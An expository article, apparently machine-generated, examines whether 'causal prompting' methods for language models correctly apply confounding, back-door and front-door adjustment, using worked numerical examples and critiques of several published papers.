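# Confounding in language-model prompting: hidden causes of spurious links between questions and answers

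## Confounding, prompts and the tools of causal inference

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences two variables, making them more closely associated than any effect of one on the other would explain. Since 2024, several research groups have applied this idea to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. They argue that a hidden influence, which they trace mostly to the model's training text, links questions to answers in ways that bypass reasoning. They have designed prompting methods meant to remove this influence.

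*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, fails on a question about the musical *Hairspray*. The question comes from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several documents. It names nine cast members and asks for the middle name of the actress who appeared alongside them. The documents in the prompt include a cast list with one more name, Kerry Butler, and a passage that gives her full name as Kerry Marie Butler, so the right answer is "Marie". The model wrote out its reasoning five times. Two attempts arrived at "Marie" and three at "Jaret", the middle name of Marissa Jaret Winokur, one of the nine people named in the question, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

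Zhao and colleagues attribute the mistake to "internal bias" in the model. They claim that some unobserved factor influences both the query and the answer, so part of the link between them is not an effect of the query. They argue that a method that could isolate the part that is an effect would select better answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, make the same case for tasks that need no outside documents, such as arithmetic and judging the sentiment of a review. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, restate the argument with much the same diagram.

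### Language models and prompts

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It writes by using those probabilities to pick one token after another. Most of what it can do comes from pre-training. Xiao and Zhu (2025) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that developers pre-train the network to predict hidden or upcoming words in a huge amount of text, so the text itself supplies the correct answers and nobody has to label it. This objective does not distinguish regularities in the world from regularities in how people write. If a phrase usually comes before a certain name in the training text, the phrase will tend to raise the probability of that name, whatever the reason for the pattern.

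The prompt is the text a user gives the model. The causal papers treat all of it as the query, Q, including any demonstrations, which are worked examples placed before the real question. The simplest demonstration is a question with its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. With eight such examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The steps the model writes before its own answer, A, are its chain of thought, C. For example, if a model prompted in this way is asked how many cars are in a lot that held three before two more arrived, it first writes that there were three, that two came, and that 3 + 2 = 5. The instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to trigger such reasoning without demonstrations,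 according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), and the *Hairspray* prompt ends with nearly those words.

A single chain of thought can go wrong by chance. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed sampling many chains for the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and taking the most common final answer. They expected correct chains to agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones. With 40 chains per question, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain brought no further gain (74.1%), because the probabilities were too similar to help much in telling good chains from bad ones.

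Voting over several chains works when the wrong answers differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still reach the right answer by vote if its wrong answers are spread over many values. The guide also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of chains, but this cannot hold for a question where the model mostly repeats one wrong answer. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a vote of five chains is wrong in about 68% of cases and a vote of 41 in about 90%. This is what Li and colleagues mean when they write that majority voting often amplifies internal bias. The same arithmetic applies to any error a model tends to repeat, whatever its cause.

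### Causal graphs and interventions

Larger samples don't remove confounding either. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) introduces the problem with an example from the statistician William Cochran. Farmers fumigate soil to control eelworms, and a researcher wants to know how this affects the oat crop. The farmers insist on choosing the plots, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured and which also affects this year's. The treated plots therefore differed from the others before fumigation. Surveying ten times as many plots would give a more precise estimate, but it would still mix the effect of fumigation with the effect of those earlier differences.

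A causal graph sets out assumptions of this sort. Each variable is a point, each arrow stands for a direct influence, and the arrows never form a loop. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it claims that there is no direct influence. In one graph for a model that reasons before answering, the question influences the reasoning, which influences the answer (Q → C → A), and a hidden factor U influences both the question and the answer (U → Q and U → A).

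In this graph U is a confounder, a common cause of two other variables. *Causal evidence in health decision making* adds that a confounder must come before both of them in time, so anything proposed as U must already be in place when the query is written. The chain of thought C is a mediator, because it carries the effect of Q to A. A collider is a variable that two arrows point to, such as A, which has arrows from C and U. These roles depend on position in the graph, and statistics alone may not reveal them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard example of a variable Y that either carries the influence of X to Z or is a common cause of both. The data can show the same pattern in either case, with X and Z correlated until Y is held fixed, so researchers have to argue for the direction of the arrows on other grounds.

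A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. A back-door path from Q to A starts with an arrow into Q, as in Q ← U → A. This path makes Q and A correlated even if Q has no influence on A. A collider blocks a path unless the analyst holds the collider, or something it affects, fixed. Any other variable on the path blocks it only if the analyst holds that variable fixed.

The notation do(Q) stands for an intervention, in which someone sets Q from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, this deletes every arrow into Q. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a potassium deficiency, present on 20% of days, makes a woman called Cheryl likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. The chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on days when she does not. If an intervention determines whether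 she eats one, the chance is 26% either way, because bananas do not affect her migraines.

### A worked example

Cheryl's case is pure confounding. The claim about language models is that the query has some real effect on the answer and a hidden factor adds to the correlation. An invented set of 1,000 test questions lets us separate these two contributions.

Let U = 1 if a question belongs to a widely copied family, such as a puzzle that many websites reprint with small changes. Half the questions do. Let Q = 1 if the question contains a familiar phrase, which reduces the query to a single feature for the sake of the example. The phrase appears in 80% of the copied questions and 20% of the others. Let C = 1 if the model's reasoning takes a given step, which happens 75% of the time when the phrase is present and 25% of the time when it is absent. Finally, let A = 1 if the model gives the stock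 answer, the one that circulates with the copied family. Its probability is

P(A=1 | C, U) = 0.1 + 0.4C + 0.4U.

The phrase affects the answer only through the reasoning step. Averaging over that step gives the probability for each kind of question. For a copied question with the phrase, it is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the other three are calculated the same way.

| Kind of question | Number | Probability of stock answer | Stock answers expected |
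|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, phrase present | 400 | 0.8 | 320 |
| Copied, phrase absent | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Not copied, phrase present | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Not copied, phrase absent | 400 | 0.2 | 80 |

An observer who records only the phrase and the answer finds 360 stock answers among the 500 questions with the phrase, a rate of 0.72, and 140 among the 500 without it, a rate of 0.28. The gap is 0.44, but the phrase raises the rate by only 0.2 both among the copied questions and among the rest. The remaining 0.24 arises because 80% of the questions with the phrase are copied, compared with 20% of those without it.

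Back-door adjustment removes the difference in mix. If U is measured, the formula is

P(A | do(Q)) = Σᵤ P(A | Q, u) P(u).

For each value u of the confounder, one takes the rate of A at the chosen Q and weights it by how common u is in the whole set. The ordinary observed rate uses the same ingredients but weights them by P(u | Q), how common u is among questions that happen to have that Q. Here the two values of U are equally common, so

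P(A=1 | do(Q=1)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

P(A=1 | do(Q=0)) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The gap under intervention is 0.2. An experimenter who inserted the phrase into all 1,000 questions and then deleted it from all of them would expect the same two rates, as long as the edits changed nothing else.

Under Pearl's back-door criterion, the variables used for this adjustment must block every back-door path, and none of them may be affected by the cause. The second condition matters here because the reasoning step, C, is easy to record, and an analyst might be tempted to hold it fixed. Comparing only questions with the same value of C removes the real effect and leaves only the spurious part of the gap, 0.24.

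Selecting on the answer causes a different problem, since A is a collider. Among questions that contain the phrase and received the stock answer, about 95% of those where the reasoning skipped the step belong to the copied family, against 88% of those where it took the step. Before this selection, the step and the family were unrelated among questions with the phrase. A researcher can create such an association by studying only a model's stock answers, or only its mistakes.

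For real models, nobody has measured values of U. Zhang and colleagues regard it as a set of biases too complex to model or detect, so they use the front-door formula, which treats the chain of thought as a mediator and does not require measuring U.

### Confounded links, memorised answers and plain errors

Memorisation alone is not confounding. In the example, copied questions get the stock answer more often whether or not the phrase is present, and a natural explanation is that the model saw that answer many times in training. This is the arrow from U to A. If the phrase were equally common in copied and other questions, there would be no arrow from U to Q, and the observed gap would be 0.2, the same as under intervention, even though the model would recite just as much. A particular wording can also trigger recall of a stored answer. Intervening on the wording would then change the answer,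 and back-door adjustment would correctly count that change as causal.

The word "spurious" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In causal inference, it describes correlation that is not due to an effect of Q on A. Language-model researchers often use it for any reliance on a feature that is irrelevant to the right answer, even when that feature does cause the model's output. Removing confounding addresses only the first kind of spurious link, so a model may still rely on irrelevant features.

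The *Hairspray* mistake may well be of the second sort, or a plain misreading. The name "Jaret" appears in the question, and a model that overlooked the word "alongside" could copy it from there without any hidden common cause. In that case the query caused the error, and a perfect estimate of the query's effect would include it. The sample is also very small. If the model were equally likely to give either name, "Jaret" would win a vote of five half the time. One question with five samples can show that voting sometimes fails, but showing confounding would require many questions and independent evidence of the common cause.

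A confounded link can still produce correct answers. Suppose the stock answer is correct for every copied question and wrong for all the others. A model that gave it whenever the phrase appeared would be right on 80% of the questions containing the phrase, although the phrase does not affect which answer is correct. Correcting the model's reliance on the phrase could lower its score on those questions. If someone inserted the phrase into every question, the uncorrected model would be right only half the time.

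## What could act as a hidden common cause in a language model

The worked example had a built-in confounder, which was whether a question belonged to a widely copied family. In a real language model, a confounder must influence both the text of a query and the model's answer. The papers on causal prompting propose several candidates, including the pre-training data, a concept inside the model, a conclusion the model reaches before writing out its reasoning, and the way people collect data. Some of these cannot be where the graphs place them.

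### Graphs with a hidden bias behind query and answer

In *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting*, which predates the current prompting methods, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied models that break a household task into steps. They treated pre-trained knowledge as an unobserved cause of the task, the previous step and the next step. In their example, a model wrongly produces the step "find television" instead of "find book", which they attribute to the strong link it has learned between "television" and "living room". They consider the confounder unobservable because they do not know the pre-training data, but anyone who had the data could count how often the two terms occur together.

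Zhang and colleagues treat U as a common cause of the whole prompt and the answer. U may be a "latent concept" that the model follows in place of its written reasoning, or an implicit reasoning result, a conclusion the model has in effect reached before it writes out its reasoning. Either would explain why a model's final answer sometimes doesn't follow from its chain of thought. But a model can reach a conclusion about a question only after processing it, so the arrow runs from Q to U. U is then a mediator, and its influence on the answer is part of the query's effect. The same applies to a concept that the model infers from the prompt. A topic or purpose that a human writer had in mind could precede the text, but that concept would belong to the writer, not the model.

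As evidence of bias, Zhang and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, did worse on altered versions of a sentiment test under every prompting method they tried. This shows that the model's answers are sensitive to changes in the text, but not that anything influenced both the text and the answers.

Zhao and colleagues add external knowledge, E, with arrows to the query, Q, and to the chain of thought. The arrow E → Q makes sense if someone wrote the question from the documents. If a search system fetched the documents afterwards, the question determined the documents, so the arrow should point the other way. Li and colleagues use the graph with E for tasks that come with documents and the simpler graph for the rest. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers opinions that a text implies without stating,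 as in "The wait time was endless", and describes the confounder as hidden knowledge or implicit bias.

All these graphs require an arrow from U to the query and another from U to the answer. The arrow to the answer is easy to accept because training shapes what a model writes, but a bias stored in a model has no obvious way to influence what a user types, so the arrow to the query is much harder to defend.

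### Selection as the source of the link

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, begin with how people produce the data. In their account, the events in a reasoning problem, V (such as husbands setting an alarm), and its logical structure, L, determine the text of the query, Q. The structure also determines the correct reasoning and answer, A. (They write E for events and S for structure.) The graph is V → Q ← L → A, so Q is a collider. Alarms can appear in problems of any structure, but most of the alarm problems in a particular collection may share one structure. Within that collection, the word "alarm" predicts the structure and therefore the answer.

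They write the prediction that a model learns from such a collection as

P(A | Q) = Σ P(A | l) P(l | Q) P(v | Q, l),

summing over all events v and structures l, and they blame the last factor for the bias. For any given l, however, that factor sums to 1 over the events, so it drops out. The bias has to enter through P(l | Q), the inference from the wording to the structure. A model that could always identify the structure from the text would have no use for the events.

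For the trained model, Gui and Ji use a different graph, in which the inherited bias is an unobserved confounder with arrows to both the events and the answer. They compare this bias to spurious patterns in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word affects the processing of the others. Such patterns can change the answer, but they cannot change which events the prompt mentions, because the prompt is written before the model processes it. Their proposed remedy, retraining with letters in place of events, does not depend on the arrow from the bias to the events.

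McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, keeps selection and confounding apart. In selection, two variables share an effect and not a cause. The effect is whether a case gets into the data, and whoever built the dataset has already held it fixed by keeping only the cases that got in. McMilin's graph is

Q ← W → S ← G → A,

where S is inclusion in the training data, W is a date or a place, and G is gender. She suggests, for example, that access to the resources behind a source like Wikipedia depended more on gender in the past than it does now. Dates and gender would then correlate among the included texts, even though the proportions of men and women have not changed over time.

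In a small simulation, McMilin draws W and G as independent random numbers and keeps only the cases where their sum, plus some noise, exceeds a high threshold. With her settings, the correlation between W and G goes from zero in the full population to about −0.7 among the cases kept. Q and A take on this artificial correlation if the query contains no cause of the answer, and McMilin calls such tasks unspecified. If the query does contain a cause of the answer, selection makes little difference to the relation between Q and A.

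McMilin then ran two tests that need only a model's outputs, on models ranging from BERT-base to GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. The first test used sentences such as "In 1953, [blank] was a teenager", which give no clue to gender. She varied the date and recorded the probabilities of male and female pronouns, averaging over 60 sentences for each date. These probabilities shifted with the date in the BERT and GPT families, and changing the place had a similar effect. A thousandfold difference in model size had little effect on the strength of the link. Later training on instructions and human feedback appeared to matter more.

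In the second test, McMilin used 480 sentences about people in various occupations to check whether the shift disappears when the sentence itself determines the pronoun. In "The doctor told the man that [blank] would be at risk without the vaccination", the blank refers to the man. With the ending "would be on vacation next week", it refers to the doctor, whose gender is unknown. Between the earliest and latest dates, the probability that RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, assigned to a female pronoun changed by 0.1 percentage points in the vaccination sentence and by 14 points in the vacation sentence. McMilin classified a sentence as leaving gender unspecified if the change exceeded half a point. Averaged over the two kinds of sentence, this rule was right about 84% of the time for both RoBERTa-large and a version of GPT-3.5 trained on instructions, where guessing would score 50%. On simpler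 sentences with only one person, the rule was right 96% of the time for the same GPT-3.5 model but only 57% for RoBERTa-large, a drop McMilin could not explain.

The tests show that dates influence pronouns in these models, mostly when the sentence doesn't determine which pronoun to use. They are weaker evidence that selection produced the correlation, because McMilin had no access to most of the training data and could not check this. Since she inserted the dates herself, the link she measured in the trained models is an effect of the query on the answer, whatever its origin.

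### The prompt comes from outside the model

The same point leads to a general objection to any graph with an arrow from the model's bias to the query. A frozen model is one whose training has ended, so its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, no longer change. Somebody supplies a prompt, and the model samples an answer. In symbols,

A = f(Q, N),

where f is the trained network, including any reasoning it writes along the way, and N is the randomness of the sampling. N is independent of the prompt. Nothing in the network influences Q, because the user has chosen the text before the network processes it.

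The bias from training is part of f, so it is the same for every prompt, and something that never varies cannot make two other things vary together. Drawing the bias as a variable U with an arrow to A doesn't help, because U is then independent of Q and P(u | Q) = P(u). Back-door adjustment and the ordinary observed rate therefore agree:

P(A | do(Q)) = Σᵤ P(A | Q, u) P(u) = Σᵤ P(A | Q, u) P(u | Q) = P(A | Q).

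If the words "living room" in a prompt make a model more likely to write "find television", then deleting them makes that answer less likely. This is by definition an effect of the query on the answer, even if it is unwanted, so there is no confounding left to remove.

In the *Hairspray* example, Zhao and colleagues present the votes, which favoured "Jaret", as estimates of P(A | Q), and claim that "Marie" has the higher probability under do(Q). For a frozen model, P(A | Q) and P(A | do(Q)) are equal, so the two names must rank in the same order under both. Any good reason for a method to rank "Marie" first must therefore be something other than the causal effect of this prompt on this model's answer.

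This argument follows from the definitions, and the papers supply most of its premises. Zhao and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, state that the query stays fixed, that they do not intervene on it, and that they can treat it as a constant. A constant cannot be confounded with anything. Ren and colleagues first call intervention on the query impossible, but later observe, correctly, that users fully control the prompt, so setting it "aligns with the semantics of the do-operator". They use this to justify estimating the prompt's effect on the chain of thought by repeated sampling. Because the same samples end in answers, they also provide an estimate of the prompt's effect on the answer.

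### Confounding in a population

Confounding exists relative to a population, the set of cases over which the variables vary. When a frozen model answers one prompt, the question Q doesn't vary. Q varies widely across the texts the model learned from, and there the arrow from the hidden cause U to Q is easy to justify, because writers usually have a topic in mind before they choose their opening words.

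Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, draw this graph, with a hidden context that influences both the opening of a text and its continuation. In their imaginary example, 75% of conversations are about the weather and the rest are fairy tales. Conversations that open with "It is a sunny day" divide evenly between the two, so a model trained to predict text will continue that opening with weather talk 50% of the time. If an intervention forced every conversation to open with the phrase, people would still have the same topics in mind, and 75% of the conversations would be about the weather. The model's figure is different because it reflects the confounding in the training text.

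The figure a model should give depends on where the prompt comes from. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner treat prompting as an intervention. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes it as conditioning on a sequence of tokens that exists in the world, which would make 50% correct. If someone types "It is a sunny day" for the same reasons as people in the corpus, the phrase is evidence about the topic and 50% is the better forecast, but if an experimenter pastes it in, it is no longer evidence about the topic. Someone who changes a crucial detail of a famous puzzle is in a similar position to the experimenter. In the corpus, the familiar wording appeared with the stock answer because both came from the same puzzle. That link doesn't hold for the altered version, but a model that learned it may give the stock answer anyway. Confounding in the corpus can therefore cause errors when the model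 is used, even though nothing inside the model influences the prompt.

The experiments by Alabdulmohsin and Steiner offer only limited support for their graph. If missing context were the main reason a model's text differs from human text, adding context to the prompt should steadily reduce the difference. They generated more than 240,000 articles and found no such steady reduction. On one statistical measure, articles prompted with a full summary were less like human text than articles prompted with unordered keywords.

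*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner case, involving outputs that a model adds to its own context. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert was told, learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize. When the model chooses, it has to pick at random and wins half the time, yet it still predicts a prize with certainty. The expert's knowledge is the confounder because it determined the choice and matched the prize's location, on which the result also depended. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model should treat its own outputs as interventions and text from outside as ordinary evidence. The argument plausibly extends to chains of thought. A confident step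 in a human solution is some evidence that the writer knew it was right, but the same step sampled by a model may be a guess.

Researchers who make claims about confounding therefore need to specify the cases they are comparing. Three populations come up in this literature, and Q, A and U mean something different in each.

| Cases compared | Q | A | U | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
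| Texts in the training corpus | The opening of a text | What the writer put next | The writer's topic, purpose or knowledge | Counts of words and phrases in training data |
| Items in a test set | A question, or a feature of it | The model's answer | How the item was made, and whether it had circulated before | Tests that remove or alter the question |
| Variants of a prompt in an experiment | The version the experimenter supplies | The model's answer to that version | None, if the experimenter assigns versions at random | Comparisons with paraphrases, edits to written reasoning, changes inside the network |

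In a test set, U can influence the wording of the questions through their makers' habits and sources. But a frozen model receives only the text, so once the whole text is accounted for, knowing where a question came from does not help predict the model's answer. A confounder can appear only when Q is just part of the text, like the familiar phrase in the worked example. The copied questions there would share other wording too, and that wording can trigger the stock answer. The arrow from U to A represents everything in the question apart from the phrase. This is a legitimate use of the idea, but it does not fit the definition in the prompting papers, where Q is the entire prompt.

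Dataset artefacts involve a different outcome, the correct answer. If the people who write a test tend to phrase questions one way when the answer is "yes" and another way when it is "no", the wording is confounded with the correct answer. A model can then score well without any reasoning, by predicting the answer from the wording. When it does, the wording is again a cause of the model's answer.

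In an experiment with prompt variants, assigning the variants at random removes every arrow into Q, as does running each question in every version, but neither method isolates the feature the experimenter meant to study. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assumes that researchers assign prompts at random, and still has to adjust for other features of the resulting texts that correlate with the one of interest. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), which deals with texts shown to human respondents, likewise warns that altering one feature will probably change others. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a further difficulty with language models, which may rebuild the whole scenario around a changed detail.

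In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They also revisited an earlier study of models' sensitivity to patients' gender and style of writing. Compared with the effect of paraphrasing, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from their biographies. Yang and colleagues call each edit a compound treatment, because it changes both the intended feature and the wording. The experimenter's own edit produces the resulting change in answers, which can look like confounding even though no hidden cause influenced the choice of prompt.

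### Adjusting an estimate or changing the model

What can be done about a link depends on whether it is confounded or is an unwanted mechanism in the model. Adjustment corrects an estimate but doesn't change the model. In the worked example, a developer would learn from the adjusted estimate that getting rid of the familiar phrase can close less than half of the observed gap in stock answers. To achieve that reduction, the developer would still have to remove the phrase from the prompts or train the model to ignore it.

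Selection can rule out adjustment based on the selected data alone. McMilin cites a theorem by Elias Bareinboim, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl that an analyst can recover the original relation between Q and A from such data only if inclusion in the data is independent of A once Q is known. In an unspecified task, the only path between Q and A runs through inclusion, so the condition fails and any correction needs outside data or further assumptions. McMilin therefore uses the date test to detect unspecified prompts and does not try to correct the answers. Someone who knows that a prompt is unspecified can add the missing detail to it.

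The causal prompting methods also change the input. Zhang and colleagues describe their procedure as an adjustment, but they carry it out by choosing new demonstrations, which produces a new query under their own definition. Better demonstrations can improve answers whether or not a confounder exists, so higher accuracy would show only that the new prompts work. To support the causal explanation, researchers would also have to name a population in which U varies, measure how much U contributes to the link between Q and A, and show that the method removes that contribution.

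## The front-door formula with the chain of thought as mediator

Pearl also gives a method, the front-door criterion, for cases where the confounder is hidden but researchers can observe how the cause produces its effect. In his example, a hidden genotype might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine, so smokers could have more cancer even if smoking were harmless. Pearl shows that if smoking can cause cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and researchers can measure the tar, then records of smoking, tar and cancer are enough to calculate the effect of smoking without an experiment or any information about genes.

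When Zhang and colleagues apply this method to prompting, the prompt replaces smoking, the chain of thought replaces tar, and the answer replaces cancer.

### Deriving the formula

The graph is again Q → C → A, with a hidden factor U that influences both Q and A. The method estimates the links from Q to C and from C to A separately, then combines them.

Only one back-door path runs from Q to C, namely Q ← U → A ← C, and the collider A blocks it. The observed relation between query and reasoning is therefore already causal:

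P(c | do(q)) = P(c | q).

The link from C to A has an open back-door path, C ← Q ← U → A. Since Q lies on this path and the analyst can observe it, back-door adjustment works with Q as the measured variable:

P(A | do(c)) = Σ_q′ P(A | c, q′) P(q′).

Here q′ runs over every query in the population, while q is the one whose effect we want to know. Because Q affects A only through C, the effect of q is the effect of each possible chain of thought, weighted by how often q produces that chain:

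P(A | do(q)) = Σ_c P(c | q) [Σ_q′ P(A | c, q′) P(q′)].

This is the front-door formula, which does not contain U. If we could measure U, the effect of C on A would be Σ_u P(A | c, u) P(u), and we can write P(u) as Σ_q′ P(u | q′) P(q′). In this graph, the reasoning C is independent of U given the query, so P(u | q′) = P(u | c, q′). The answer A is independent of the query given C and U, so P(A | c, u) = P(A | c, u, q′). Substituting both equalities and summing over u gives the expression in square brackets.

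Pearl derives the formula in two ways, by eliminating U and by using his do-calculus, a set of rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about observed frequencies. His later book states the general theorem without proof. Javidian and Valtorta (2018) prove it in *A Proof of the Front-Door Adjustment Formula*.

In the worked example, an analyst who knows nothing about U can still record how often the model gives the stock answer for each combination of phrase and reasoning step:

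| Reasoning | Phrase present | Phrase absent | Average over queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the step | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Skips the step | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The two kinds of query are equally common, so the last column is a simple average. It shows that taking the step raises the probability of the stock answer by 0.4, which is the figure built into the example. The model takes the step 75% of the time when the phrase is present and 25% of the time when it is absent, so

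P(A=1 | do(Q=1)) = 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.6

P(A=1 | do(Q=0)) = 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.4.

These are the true values, recovered without measuring U.

### The three conditions

Pearl's theorem requires three things of the chain of thought:

1. C carries the whole effect of Q on A.
2. Nothing unmeasured causes both Q and C.
3. Q blocks every back-door path from C to A.

The smoking example has drawn objections on these grounds. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) attributes two of them to Freedman: smoking might cause cancer through something other than tar, and the gene might affect tar deposits. According to *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025), researchers have seldom applied the criterion to real data, though epidemiology has some recent examples. In one of these, the mediator is the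 time from dispatch to thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves blood clots.

Suppose the phrase also directly adds 0.1 to the probability of the stock answer, whatever the reasoning, so C no longer carries the whole effect. Inserting the phrase now raises the rate by 0.3, but the formula still gives 0.2. Averaging over q′ gives both kinds of question the same share of the extra 0.1, so it cancels out of the comparison. The formula therefore treats any direct influence of the query as if it were confounding.

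Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, prove that this condition is necessary. If any route from cause to outcome bypasses the mediator, the formula is wrong for some probabilities consistent with the graph. They also show that the formula remains correct in some graphs that violate one or both of the other conditions.

A language model still has the question in its context when it writes the final answer, so the question may also influence the answer directly. Zhang and colleagues write that the chain of thought and the answer have no actual causal relationship when the answer does not follow from the chain. If that were literally true, C would carry none of the question's effect on the answer, and the formula would return the overall frequency P(A) for every query, as if the question made no difference.

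### When the hidden factor also influences the reasoning

A gene that affects tar deposits corresponds, in prompting, to an arrow from U to C. This arrow violates two conditions, because it makes U an unmeasured cause of both Q and C and opens a path from C to A, C ← U → A, that Q cannot block.

Suppose the model is also more likely to take the reasoning step if the question belongs to the copied family:

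P(C=1 | Q, U) = 0.05 + 0.5Q + 0.4U.

Averaged over all the questions, the phrase still raises the chance of the step from 25% to 75%. Inserting it everywhere would therefore still give a rate of 0.6, and deleting it everywhere would give 0.4. The other figures change:

| | Phrase present | Phrase absent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Front-door estimate | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
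| True rate under intervention | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The spurious part of the observed gap is 0.34, and the correction removes only 0.07 of it because the formula now overestimates both effects. The phrase appears to raise the chance of the step by 0.74 when it actually raises it by 0.5, and the step appears to raise the chance of the stock answer by 0.63 when it actually raises it by 0.4. The formula multiplies these estimates, which compounds the errors.

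No other formula would work here because, as Pearl points out, the effect cannot be recovered from this kind of data when Q and C share a hidden cause and C lies on the route from Q to A. For example, U alone might determine whether the phrase appears, while the reasoning and answer respond to U but never to the phrase. With suitable probabilities, this process would produce exactly the same frequencies of Q, C and A, even though inserting the phrase would have no effect. The data are therefore consistent with both an effect of 0.2 and no effect.

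Zhang and colleagues leave out this arrow to simplify their graph. In an appendix, they concede that U may affect the chain of thought, and that separate hidden factors may confound the link from prompt to reasoning and the link from reasoning to answer. They defend the simpler graph on the grounds that models often begin to reason correctly and go wrong only when they derive the answer. That would be evidence for an arrow from U to A, but would not rule out another from U to C. Li and colleagues defend a single confounder in the same way, but their introduction says that models may rationalise an answer they were already disposed to give, in which case a hidden factor would be shaping the reasoning.

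The *Hairspray* example doesn't fit the defence well either. In the wrong chain of thought that Zhao and colleagues print, the model switches to Marissa Jaret Winokur by its second step, well before it extracts a middle name.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that grouping many varied chains of thought reduces the effect of any single biased one. Sampling more chains improves the estimate of P(c | q), but it would not fix the failure in the worked example, because the front-door estimate of 0.46 already assumes exact knowledge of every observed probability.

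Wu and Robeva's relaxed criterion does not help. It still forbids an open back-door path from cause to mediator, and Q ← U → C is one. It also requires that, with the mediator held fixed, no open path to the outcome starts with an arrow out of the cause. Holding C fixed opens Q → C ← U → A, because C is a collider on that path. This second problem would remain even if U had no influence on Q.

Wu and Robeva give a small example in which the outcome Y influences the mediator Z. X and Y are independent fair coin flips, with values 0 and 1, and Z is equally likely to be set to 0, 1, the value of X or the value of Y. Setting X to 0 cannot affect Y, so the probability that Y is 0 remains 1/2, but the front-door formula gives 8/15. A model that settled on an answer and then wrote reasoning to fit it would have a similar structure.

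An arrow from U to C is hard to avoid in a test set, because U can reach the model only through the wording of a question. The model processes the whole question before it generates its chain of thought, so any wording that prompts the stock answer can also affect the reasoning.

### Holding the query fixed

Even if all three conditions hold, the formula needs Q to vary, because the inner sum over q′ does the correcting. In the original example, it replaces 0.82, the rate for questions with the phrase where the model takes the step, with 0.70, the average over both kinds of question. If the population contains only one query, then P(q′) is 1 for that query and the formula becomes

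Σ_c P(c | q) P(A | c, q) = P(A | q).

For questions with the phrase, this is 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.72, the uncorrected rate. Self-consistency already estimates this rate.

Pearl's definition of a recoverable effect assumes that every combination of the observed variables has a positive probability. Entire prompts and chains of thought don't meet this assumption in practice. To compute the inner sum, we need to know how often the model gives answer A when the same chain follows each of the other queries, but a chain about the cast of *Hairspray* will practically never follow a question about cars in a lot. An experimenter could paste it there, but the model would then be answering a different question, and it is unclear what we could learn from its answer about the original one.

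Zhang and colleagues keep the sum over prompts in their formula, but in practice they vary only the demonstrations, because editing the test question would change its meaning. Any familiar phrase in the test question therefore stays in every version of the prompt, and the average cannot correct for a link between that phrase and U. They also select demonstrations to suit each chain of thought, whereas the weights P(q′) in the formula are the same for every chain.

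Ren and colleagues propose what they call a variant for fixed queries:

P(A | do(Q)) = Σ_c P(c | do(Q)) P(A | do(c)).

This is an intermediate step in the standard derivation. They then expand P(A | do(c)) as an average over prompts, which turns the variant back into the standard formula.

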